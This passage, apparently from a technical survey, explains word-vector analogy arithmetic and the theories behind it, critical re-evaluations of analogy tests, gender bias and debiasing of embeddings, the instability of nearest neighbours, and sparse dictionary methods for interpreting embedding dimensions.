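People naturally wondered whether the neural network had created these regularities. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, answered this by giving the same test to plain rows of positive PMI, with one column for each context word and its position. They first showed that, for vectors of length 1, the arithmetic amounts to finding the word x with the highest value of

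cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

So the answer should be similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*. This makes the method less mysterious and also explains some of its failures. For "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?", the positive PMI rows gave these similarities:

| Similarity to | Mosul | Iraq |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England (added) | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Baghdad (added) | 0.244 | 0.206 |
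| London (subtracted) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.244 | 0.217 |

*Mosul* scored highest because its similarity to *Baghdad* outweighed the other similarities, even though *Iraq* was more similar to *England*. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied the two desirable similarities and divided by the undesirable one, which gave small similarities more influence. With this change, *Iraq* scored 0.259 and *Mosul* 0.236.

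On the Google set, the sum gave 62.7% accuracy with skip-gram vectors and 45.1% with the PMI rows. Multiplication raised these scores to 66.7% and 68.2%. The regularities were therefore already in the table of word counts, and skip-gram had preserved them in only 600 numbers per word. Accuracy varied widely by subject, and skip-gram with multiplication scored 91% on the capitals of common countries but only 15% on currencies.

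### Why the differences line up

Most explanations of analogy arithmetic begin with ratios. If *he* is four times as likely near *king* as near *queen*, perhaps it is also four times as likely near *man* as near *woman*. When the two ratios are equal for every context word, their logarithms are equal too, and the PMI rows satisfy king − queen = man − woman. The small table above has this property, and vectors that reproduce such a table exactly have it too. But real ratios are only roughly equal, and real vectors have far too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly.

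In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues addressed the short vectors by assuming that words occupy positions in a space of meanings and that a text is a random walk through this space, so words that are close together tend to occur together. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two words approximates their PMI, and small departures from equal ratios have little effect. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that an even spread would make every dimension equally important. In PMI tables made from Wikipedia, their importance varies widely.

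Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales (2019) explained word analogies through paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if similar words occur around them. If *king* and *woman* together paraphrase *queen* and *man* together, then the sums of their vectors should be nearly equal, and *king* minus *man* should nearly equal *queen* minus *woman*, with error terms that the theory specifies. A reply, *Paraphrases Do Not Explain Word Analogies*, argues that the paraphrases this explanation needs do not hold in practice.

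Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), instead related analogies to distance. They added log P(x, y) to the PMI of two words and showed that the squared distance between the words' vectors decreases linearly with this sum. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equal, so the sum must be the same for *man* and *woman* as for *king* and *queen*. The main theorem requires vectors that reproduce the table exactly, although the paper explains why some noise is tolerable. Korchinski and colleagues describe a later experiment that fits poorly with this theory. Gender analogies still worked after researchers removed the direct co-occurrences of pairs like *king* and *queen*, on which the distances are supposed to depend.

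None of these accounts establishes which approximation of the PMI table short vectors encode. The choice greatly affects analogy accuracy, as Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) show in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers, word2vec answered 68.0% of the Google analogy questions correctly. Compressing the PMI table with singular value decomposition gave vectors that answered 8.4% correctly, and using positive PMI instead raised this to 50.6%. Plain PMI does badly because word pairs that rarely occur together have very large negative values, and the compression mostly fits those values.

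Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec objective with a simpler approximation that they could solve exactly. If r is the number of times more often than chance that a pair occurs, the target for that pair is then

2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

instead of log r. For r = 2 the two are almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.69. But for a pair that never occurs, the new target is −2 instead of minus infinity. Compressing a table of these values gave 66.3% on the analogy questions, nearly as good as word2vec. The solution also describes the order of learning. Training picks out the strongest pattern in the table, then the next strongest, until it runs out of dimensions. On Wikipedia the first three patterns corresponded roughly to biography, government and geography.

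The theory requires one vector per word instead of two and a particular weighting of word pairs. But the close match in both scores and patterns is good evidence that the approximation preserves the important properties.

To explain why the table contains parallelograms, Korchinski and colleagues propose that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute affects the word's contexts independently. In the small table, being female doubles the chance of occurring near *gown* and being royal multiplies it by four, so the factor for queen is eight. With the raw numbers, king − man + woman gives 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 for *gown*, not 8. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the same calculation becomes 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, which is log₂ 8, the correct value for queen. If there are d attributes, the whole logarithmic table fits into about d dimensions,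 so short vectors are enough and the analogies are exact.

On Wikipedia, logarithms gave better analogies than raw ratios, as the theory predicts. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio before taking logarithms, which avoids the infinities that plain PMI produces. The theory also explains the experiment with the missing pairs. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 cells. Only 256 of those cells are for pairs that differ only in gender, so blanking them out barely changes the main patterns. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the equivalent pairs from the Wikipedia counts, accuracy hardly fell.

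I find this explanation the most convincing because its predictions about real text turn out to be right. It is still a great simplification, as its inventors admit, because words like *bank* have several meanings and some attributes depend on others. It also assumes a list of attributes, so it explains how attributes would produce parallelograms but doesn't show that English words have such a list.

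### From differences to directions

If the vector difference from *man* to *woman* is the same as the one from *king* to *queen*, that difference might represent gender throughout the space. Mikolov and colleagues found some support for this. Averaging the differences from ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, as we would expect if each difference were a shared direction plus some noise.

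But direction alone was a poor guide to the answer. Levy and Goldberg also tried choosing the word whose difference from *king* pointed most nearly the same way as the difference from *man* to *woman*, regardless of its distance from *king*. Skip-gram's accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. This method tends to find words that are female but unrelated to royalty. In another test, where all the candidates were already related, direction alone did better than the usual arithmetic, at 45% against 38%. So the directions carry information about relations, but much of the success on the Google set came from choosing words close to those in the question.

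Karkada and colleagues (2025) found that the difference between two forms of a verb, such as *went* and *going*, combined a handful of the patterns learned in training, along with a lot of noise, rather than matching a single pattern. Many of these patterns had to do with history or change over time. A direction that is meaningful to people may therefore be a mixture of the directions most natural for the model.

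The idea behind analogy arithmetic outlasted the enthusiasm for word vectors. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on interpreting language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) see its clear influence on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. They also point out that sparse autoencoders still assume linearity.

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them properly. A single direction for the months of the year, for example, would put December and January at opposite ends. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues studied the months in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so in a table of these co-occurrences, each month's row is roughly the previous month's row shifted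 by one. The main patterns in such a table are waves, and the sine and cosine forms of the slowest wave together arrange the months in a circle. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia contain this circle, and so do the activations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the reasoning to other kinds of symmetry.

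## What re-tests of word vectors found, 2016 to 2020

The arithmetic that turns *king* into *queen* relies on removing *king*, *man* and *woman* from the possible answers before the program looks for the word nearest to king − man + woman. The early papers on analogies mention this rule, but most accounts leave it out. From 2016 on, several researchers measured how much of the arithmetic's success depended on it.

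### The forbidden answers

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed only in context window size and tested them on the Google analogy questions. For "a is to b as c is to what?", the word nearest to b − a + c was c itself in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, so taking the nearest word as the answer almost never works.

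A person would also ignore the words in the question, as Linzen concedes. But the rule makes it possible to succeed for the wrong reason. If the nearest neighbour of *banana* is *bananas*, a program that may not answer *banana* will get the plural right even if the difference it adds is useless. Linzen therefore proposed null baselines that leave out part of the question. One ignores a and looks for the word closest to b + c. Another ignores both a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. These are the overall accuracies:

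| Words of context on each side | Full method | Ignoring a | Ignoring a and b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The full method always beat the baselines, so the differences between words contribute something. But the vectors that ranked last by total score gave the best evidence that these differences are consistent. With five words of context, the nearest neighbour of c, the third word in the question, was the right answer to 70% of the questions about plurals. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it still gave the right answer to 45% of them.

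Linzen also reversed the questions. If the step from *Athens* to *Greece* is the same as the step from other capitals to their countries, it should work equally well backwards. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, which can be explained by a state having many cities. That doesn't explain the drop for the capitals of common countries, where accuracy fell from 90% to 53%.

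Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, repeated the analogy test on published vectors from GloVe, a 2014 method that builds vectors from co-occurrence counts. Allowing the input words as answers reduced the score on the Google set from 71.9% to 19.4% for vectors of 300 numbers, and from 46.2% to 30.4% for vectors of 50 numbers. The longer vectors scored higher than the shorter ones only when the input words were excluded.

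### Doctors, nurses and programmers

The rule distorts results most when one of the forbidden words might be the right answer. The best-known example is in the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, which brought gender bias in word vectors to wide attention. An unbiased answer would presumably be *computer programmer*, but the rule prevented the program from giving it.

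Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the rule against answering with a word from the question and asked again, using the same Google News vectors. The answer changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", it changed from *nurse* to *doctor*. Without the rule, however, the program tends to repeat a word from the question whatever the subject. Its accuracy on the ordinary Google questions fell from 74% to 21%, so it is hardly a reliable measure of bias either.

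Researchers' choices distorted the findings further. Nissim and colleagues examined three versions of a paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. In the first, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally run their queries backwards and still found examples that seemed to show the bias they expected. In the third, some reported words were far down the list of answers. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce one of these results, the reported word, *warzone*, ranked 7,172nd on average.

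Bolukbasi and colleagues used a less subjective method, which searches for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as a given pair, but its results vary with the settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the answer was *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife* or *gynecologist*, depending on the size of the vocabulary and the permitted distance between the words.

Nissim and colleagues insist that word vectors do contain bias, and none of these findings shows otherwise. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues had found that the gender associations of words for occupations correlate with employment figures. This is much better evidence than a striking analogy because it compares a whole list of occupations with an outside standard.

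### Which relations work

The Google questions were also unusually easy. More than half of the semantic ones are about countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced set of 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each. The paper's GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google questions but only 28.5% on the new ones.

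Vectors made by compressing a table of pointwise mutual information showed the same pattern of easy and hard relations. With three words of context on each side, they scored 77% for capitals and 71% for regular plurals, but 0% for animals and their homes (*fox* and *den*) and 0% for adding *-less* to a noun. They scored only 25% for male and female pairs, the relation in the most famous example.

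Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used the same set to compare the standard arithmetic with and without the rule. They also tried a supervised method. It learns from examples what the answers have in common (being words for women, say) and then picks the member of that class closest to c. These are their results for GloVe:

| Type of relation | Example | Arithmetic, with the rule | Arithmetic, without it | Supervised, with the rule |
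| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | *strong*, *stronger* | 59.5% | 10.5% | 77.9% |
| Word formation | *bake*, *baker* | 8.2% | 0.3% | 29.0% |
| Dictionary relations | *sofa*, *couch* | 10.2% | 2.1% | 25.2% |
| Facts about the world | *Athens*, *Greece* | 26.3% | 10.8% | 45.1% |

The supervised method did just as well without the rule, so the vectors contained much information that the arithmetic did not extract. However, the supervised method needs labelled examples and only works when the answers form a coherent class.

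The column without the rule also understates how close the right answer often was. For inflections, it was the nearest word only 10.5% of the time but among the nearest three 72.2% of the time, often ranked just behind the words from the question.

Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on how close the answer was to c. The arithmetic was right 85.5% of the time when their cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, but 1.3% of the time when it was below 0.1. This helps to explain why inflections do well, since *strong* and *stronger* appear in similar contexts. It also limits any single set of vectors, because a word takes part in many relations and can't be close to all its partners.

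The differences between word vectors were not very regular either. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using each of ten pairs, such as *tell* and *retell*. Only *apply* and *reapply* worked. The other nine pairs led to *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*.

### What survived

The regularities could be real even though the test was flawed. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) separated whether the regularities exist from whether the test is sound by working out what the test requires.

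Write p for the difference b − a and q for the difference d − c, where d is the right answer, and suppose that all the word vectors have length 1. Then d is closer than c to the point c + p only if

p · q > 1 − cos(c, d)

The right-hand side is half the squared length of q. If p and q are equally long, which Fournier and colleagues found to be roughly true, the condition becomes

cos(p, q) > 0.5

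For the expected answer to rank above c, the two differences must point within 60 degrees of each other, whatever their length. The program returns c because the differences aren't parallel enough. Rogers and colleagues and Schluter had both suggested that it does so because the differences are small, but they are about as long as the word vectors themselves.

A cosine of 0.5 is a demanding standard. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.2 could still reflect a real regularity. But it could also arise simply because all the countries are in one region of the space and all the capitals in another. Any line from a country to a capital would then point roughly the same way, including the line from France to Beijing. Schluter had made a similar point about the popular two-dimensional plots of countries and capitals, which tend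 to show nearly parallel lines whenever the two groups form separate clusters.

Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs, matching each country with the wrong capital, and compared them with the true pairs. Their score is the probability that the difference vectors of two randomly chosen true pairs are more parallel than those of two shuffled pairs. It is 0.5 if the pairing has no effect and 1 if the true pairs are always more parallel. Shuffled pairs are a much better baseline than random vectors, because shuffling keeps the two classes intact and removes only the relation between their members.

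Several standard kinds of word vector passed this test on the relations in the set by Gladkova and colleagues. The separation of classes alone may explain part of the success on analogies, but not all of it. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) accepts both that the directional regularities are real and that the usual test measures them poorly. The evidence still shows that some relations tend to have a shared direction, but adding this direction to a word gives the right answer for only a minority of relations, and usually only with the help of the rule.

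### Neighbours that change

Many researchers also interpret word vectors by listing a word's nearest neighbours. These lists can be checked by training again with another seed. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, defined a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two sets of vectors share. They trained word2vec three times on arts coverage from the *New York Times* and listed the neighbours of *international* each time. All three lists included *national* and *metropolitan*, but only two included *ballet* and only one included *jazz*. On average, two lists shared four of their ten words.

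Rare words, which have few contexts to learn from, were less stable, but stability also varied enormously among words that occurred 100 to 200 times. Wendlandt and colleagues tried to predict stability from many properties of the words, the texts and the training methods. Together these accounted for 30% of the variation, and frequency alone for less than 1%. Stability was higher when both sets of vectors came from the same kind of text. GloVe was the most stable method, with compressed tables of mutual information close behind and word2vec well below them. Most of the texts were small by the standards of word2vec (the arts section had only 28,161 sentences), so the figures probably exaggerate the problem for vectors trained on billions of words.

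Maria Antoniak and David Mimno looked at the choice of documents in a parallel study, also from 2018. They were concerned with people who use word vectors to study the language of a particular community or period, and who often have only a small corpus. They repeatedly drew random samples of documents from the same collection and trained vectors on each. The neighbours changed with the sample, so a few documents could affect what a researcher might report as a fact about the whole community. Antoniak and Mimno recommended averaging over many samples instead of relying on one set of vectors. (The latents of sparse autoencoders raise the same issue.)

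Instability matters less when the vectors are only inputs to another program. Wendlandt and colleagues used word2vec vectors in a part-of-speech tagger. When they kept the vectors fixed, the tagger got 85.0% of the tags right and made more errors on unstable words. Accuracy rose to 95.5% when they let training adjust the vectors, and the vectors of unstable words generally moved the furthest. Two taggers may have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) measures the percentage of individual predictions that change when one set of vectors replaces another.

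### Effects of frequency and training method

Some patterns in the vectors come from the training procedure and have little to do with meaning. Mimno and Laure Thompson found in 2017 that skip-gram's word vectors occupy a narrow cone and its context vectors point the opposite way. Levy and Goldberg's formula may explain this. In it, the dot product of a word vector and a context vector equals the pair's mutual information minus log k, where k is the number of false neighbours used in training for each real one. With k = 5, a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts should have a dot product of −log 5, or −1.61. Most pairs in a large vocabulary occur together no more often than that, so most dot products have to be negative, and pointing the two sets of vectors in opposite directions is an easy way to achieve this.

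Mimno and Thompson found that word vectors trained by skip-gram with negative sampling point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone. This effect depends on the ratio of false to real neighbours used in training, which people choose for practical reasons. GloVe's vectors do not form such a cone. A cosine of 0.3 between two words can therefore indicate different degrees of similarity in different sets of vectors, even if both sets were trained on the same text.

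Word frequency also affects the vectors. In 2015 Tobias Schnabel and colleagues showed that a simple classifier can often tell common words from rare ones using only their vectors. Wendlandt and colleagues found that the stability of word2vec's neighbour lists varied substantially with word frequency, while the stability of GloVe's lists stayed fairly constant. Two words may therefore be close partly because they are about equally common, and a reader cannot tell this from the list.

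### Similarity scores and practical results

The other standard test compared the vectors with human judgments. People rated the similarity of a few hundred pairs of words, and the vectors scored well if their cosines put the pairs in much the same order. The test took little time or money, and researchers often used it to choose between methods.

In 2016, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues collected the objections to testing word vectors against human similarity ratings. The most damaging was that scores on these tests correlate only weakly with performance on downstream tasks. One reason is that the ratings mix similarity with relatedness. Some raters score *cup* and *coffee* as similar because they are closely related, though they are not alike. Another reason is that tasks differ in which words should be close together. A part-of-speech tagger benefits if *walked* is close to other past tenses,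 while a search engine may do better if it is close to *walk* and *stroll*, so no single ranking of word pairs can suit both.

The analogy test has the same weakness, since the vectors that Turian and colleagues found useful did badly on it. Someone who wants vectors for a particular task should test them on that task.

### Removing a gender direction

If gender is a direction in the space, we should be able to remove it. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this in 2016. They took the differences between ten pairs such as *she* and *he* and found the main direction these had in common. The gender bias of any other word was then its projection on this direction, meaning how far its vector extends along it. For a direction g of length 1, the projection of w is w · g, and subtracting it gives

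w′ = w − (w · g) g

The new vector has a projection of exactly zero, so by the chosen definition it has no bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*. They also adjusted dozens of gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally close to both members. The vectors did as well as before on word-similarity tests.

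Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for it elsewhere. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and had a program sort the altered vectors into two clusters without labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. They repeated both experiments on vectors by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, whose training method tries to collect the gender information in a single number that users can then discard. Guessing would give 50% in every case:

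| | Clusters match original bias | Classifier accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original word2vec | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Gender direction removed | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary GloVe | 100% | 98.7% |
| Gender number discarded | 85.6% | 96.5% |

Three invented vectors show how this can happen. The first number is the projection on the gender direction, with positive values for male:

| | Before | After |
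| --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | (−1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| receptionist | (−1, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| captain | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

All three words now have a bias of zero. But the cosine of *nurse* and *receptionist* has only fallen from 0.91 to 0.89, and *captain* is still far from both. Anyone who knows that *receptionist* was a female-biased word can guess that *nurse* was too. In real text, words that people use mostly about women share many contexts besides *she* and *her*, and those contexts affect hundreds of other dimensions.

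The measure was misleading because it used the same direction as the removal. The subtraction guaranteed a projection of zero, so a zero result showed that the arithmetic was correct but not whether gender information remained. In the original vectors, the projection had been a good indicator of bias because it correlated with the other differences. Removing it ended that correlation but left the other differences in place. The word-similarity tests couldn't reveal the problem either, since vectors that keep their old neighbours score well on them.

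Some of the associations Gonen and Goldberg recovered reflect ordinary meaning. Their most female-biased words include *bra* and *breastfeeding*, which ought to be near other words about women. That explanation is much weaker for professions, which they also examined. They counted the male-biased words among each profession's nearest neighbours and compared the count with the profession's original bias. The correlation was 0.75 before the removal and 0.61 after it. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program that learns from past hiring decisions which résumés to prefer could pick up gender from such associations, even if it could not use the direction from *she* to *he*. They did not build such a program to test this.

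*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) introduced a method that reduces words' projection onto the gender direction and also moves them away from neighbours that are close mainly because of gender. It also introduced a measure of such closeness. A low score on that measure would leave the same doubt about whether gender information remained, unless a separately trained classifier also failed to recover the words' gender.

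## Sparse dictionaries for word vectors, 1996 to 2021

The dimensions of a word vector have no labels, and looking at the words that score highest on a dimension rarely helps explain what it represents. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) tried this with the dimensions that matter most for *mathematics* in a set of GloVe vectors. One of them also has large values for *Kashmir*, *algorithms* and *heat*, and another for *robes*, *Tito* and *dioceses*.

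Rotation explains why. Here are three invented word vectors before and after a rotation that turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y):

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cherry | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| strawberry | (4, 0) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| data | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |

In both columns, the dot product of *cherry* and *strawberry* is 20 and that of *cherry* and *data* is 0. Skip-gram's predictions depend only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so rotating both sets together leaves the predictions unchanged. Nearest neighbours and analogies also stay the same. Only the left-hand axes could be read as "fruit" and "computing", but nothing in the training objective favours them. Smilkov and Reif (2016) write in *Embedding Projector* that finding meaningful directions in such a space can be a goal in itself.

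### Sparse coding

The method that researchers later used to find such directions came from the study of vision. Cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether such a code would result from describing natural images with as few active parts as possible. They wrote each small patch of an image, I, as a sum of atoms φᵢ in amounts aᵢ, and looked for the atoms and amounts that minimize

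E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The left-hand term sums the squared errors over all the pixels. The right-hand term penalizes activity, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried several versions of S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), and got similar results.

The penalty on activity distinguishes between rotations that have the same error. With the axes as atoms, S(x) = |x| and σ = 1, both versions of the three word vectors have zero error, but the left-hand version has a penalty of 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 and the right-hand one has a penalty of 7 + 5.6 + 7 = 19.6. The penalty favors one rotation only because the words already lie along two lines. If they were spread evenly in all directions, every rotation would have about the same penalty.

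Training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the atoms fixed and finds the amounts for each patch that minimize the error plus the penalty on the amounts. It then adjusts the atoms slightly to reduce the remaining error. It also has to control the lengths of the atoms, because doubling an atom and halving its amount would lower the penalty without changing the sum.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. Nearly all the atoms became small striped patterns, each with its own position, angle and scale, much like the cells' preferred stimuli. Principal components analysis, which picks perpendicular directions of greatest variation, gave patterns that covered the whole patch. Some were striped too, but they looked the same when the photographs were replaced with noise that had the frequency content of natural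 scenes, so their stripes were not evidence of edges.

The pair also ran two checks that later work on words often lacked. First, they built artificial images from known components, and the program recovered those components even when they weren't perpendicular. Second, they compared the trained atoms with random ones. The random atoms also produced fairly sparse amounts, because the procedure pushes amounts toward zero whatever the atoms are, so sparse output alone is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured structure in the data. The trained atoms produced sparser amounts, with an entropy of 4.0 bits against 4.6 for the random atoms.

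A dictionary can also be *overcomplete*, meaning that it has more atoms than the data have dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. With such a dictionary, each vector has infinitely many exact descriptions, and the penalty on activity selects one that uses few atoms.

### Finding the odd word out

The usual test of whether a set of atoms is meaningful came from research on topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. Researchers had mostly judged these models by the probability they assigned to unseen documents, and then presented a few good-looking topics as examples.

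*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) proposed a test called word intrusion. It takes the five most probable words of a topic and adds an intruder that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. People see the six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. *Apple* is easy to spot among *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *pig* and *cow*. If the topic has no theme, people can only guess, and are right about one time in six.

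The group trained three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and paid eight people to answer each question. One topic's leading words were *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*, and seven of the eight people chose *taxis*. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best but did worst with the human judges. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have slightly less interpretable topics. Merialdo had similarly found in 1994 that training made text more probable and tags less accurate.

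The comparison doesn't show that better prediction causes worse topics, because it covers only 18 combinations of model, size and corpus, and one kind of model accounts for much of the pattern. Chang and colleagues also point out that in a correlated topic model the intruder may come from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot. The test therefore measures how distinct the topics are as well as how coherent each one is.

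### Long vectors full of zeros

In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell applied sparsity to words by factorizing a table of co-occurrence statistics into non-negative parts. Subramanian and colleagues use Pittsburgh to illustrate a psychological argument for ruling out negative values. People asked to describe the city might mention its large bridges, but nobody would mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

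Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished word vectors instead of counts, so their method works with vectors of any kind. For word vectors xᵢ, a dictionary D and amounts aᵢ, they minimized

Σ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖²

Here ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the amounts, and the last term keeps the atoms' entries small. GloVe vectors of 300 numbers became vectors of 3,000, of which 91% were zeros. The new vectors scored 4.2 points higher than the originals on average across seven tasks and four kinds of word vector. Replacing every nonzero amount in a non-negative version with 1 raised the gain to 4.8 points, so which atoms a word used mattered more than how much of each it used. Some of the gain may come from having more numbers per vector rather than from sparsity, since scores rose steadily until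 the vectors had ten times as many numbers as the originals.

In a word intrusion test, three judges tried to pick the intruder from five words, the other four of which were a column's top words. They averaged 57% with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. Guessing would give 20%, so 57% is surprisingly high for columns that supposedly mean nothing. It is probably that high because Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 columns with the highest variance in each set of vectors.

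Subramanian and colleagues drew columns at random instead, and the scores for the older methods were much lower:

| | Original | Faruqui's method | SPINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

SPINE, their own method, is a sparse autoencoder. It turns a word vector x of 300 numbers into 1,000 activations z, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = f(Wx + b)

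x̂ = Vz + b′

The function f replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Sparse coding has to solve a new minimization problem for every word, while the autoencoder applies the same formula to all of them. (The autoencoders that researchers later trained on language models have the same layout, with different ways of enforcing sparsity.)

SPINE's loss adds two penalties to the squared reconstruction error. The first applies to any unit whose average activation over all the words exceeds 0.15. That alone would not make the activations sparse, because a unit can have a low average by being slightly active for every word. The second penalty therefore sums z(1 − z) over the activations z, a term that is zero only when z is 0 or 1. This second penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1 for a unit with an activation of 0.5 for each of four words, and zero for a unit with the same average that is fully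 active for two of the words and off for the other two.

The word *remote* activates one unit that also responds to *villages* and *huts*, another that responds to *mountainous* and *hilly*, and another that responds to *button* and *keyboard*. SPINE's intrusion scores are impressive, but the comparison with Faruqui's method favours SPINE because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgments, while the recommended settings for Faruqui's method came from a word-similarity test.

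SPINE improved performance on all six classification tasks when it started from GloVe, but on only three when it started from word2vec, where it made the other three worse. Word-similarity scores fell in both cases. Using 2,000 or more units made them easier to interpret, but task performance fell severely. If every word had its own unit, each unit would have a perfectly clear meaning, but the vectors would not capture any similarity between words. A high intrusion score alone therefore does not show that a dictionary is good.

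### The senses of *tie*

The invented row for *apple* was exactly the sum of a fruit part and a computing part. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that real vectors of ambiguous words have much the same structure, and explained why.

They built on their earlier model of text as a random walk through a space of meanings. In the revised model, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of its average context, meaning the average vector of the words around it. Suppose that 40% of the occurrences of *tie* refer to clothing and 60% to a drawn match. The average context of *tie* is then 0.4 times the average clothing context plus 0.6 times the average match context. A linear transformation preserves such sums, so

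v(tie) ≈ 0.4 v(clothing sense) + 0.6 v(match sense)

where the vectors on the right are those that training would produce if someone had marked every occurrence of *tie* with its sense.

The transformation was necessary. Arora and colleagues fitted it on two-thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining words. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real vectors, compared with 0.58 without the transformation. The transformation mainly shrinks the directions associated with very common words like *with* and *the*, which would otherwise dominate any average of contexts.

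Even if we know that a word's vector is a sum, we can't identify the parts from that vector alone, because it can be split in endless ways. Suppose the clothing sense of *tie* is (5, 0), the match sense is (0, 5), and *tie* itself is (2, 3). Then *tie* is 0.4 × (5, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 5), but it is also 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1). We can choose between these sums by considering the whole vocabulary. *Shirt* and *jacket* lie near (5, 0) and *goalless* lies near (0, 5), so atoms in those two directions help to describe many words, while (1, 1) would be useful only for *tie*.

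The group therefore looked for about 2,000 atoms that could rebuild all the word vectors, with at most five atoms per word. These are the atoms that the program found for *tie*, with some of the nearest words to each:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The clothing and drawn-match senses are clear, but two of the atoms concern sport, and the operatic one is probably a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong. Allowing more atoms per word added more noise, because the squared amounts can add up to only about the squared length of the word's vector, which would force many of them to be very small.

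They chose the number of atoms by running the program several times from different random starts. At around 2,000, a large share of the atoms in one run had a close match in another, and merging the duplicates gave a dictionary of about the same size. Few earlier studies of induced units had used agreement between runs to choose a setting. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless, either because they were used to represent a great many words or because no words were near them.

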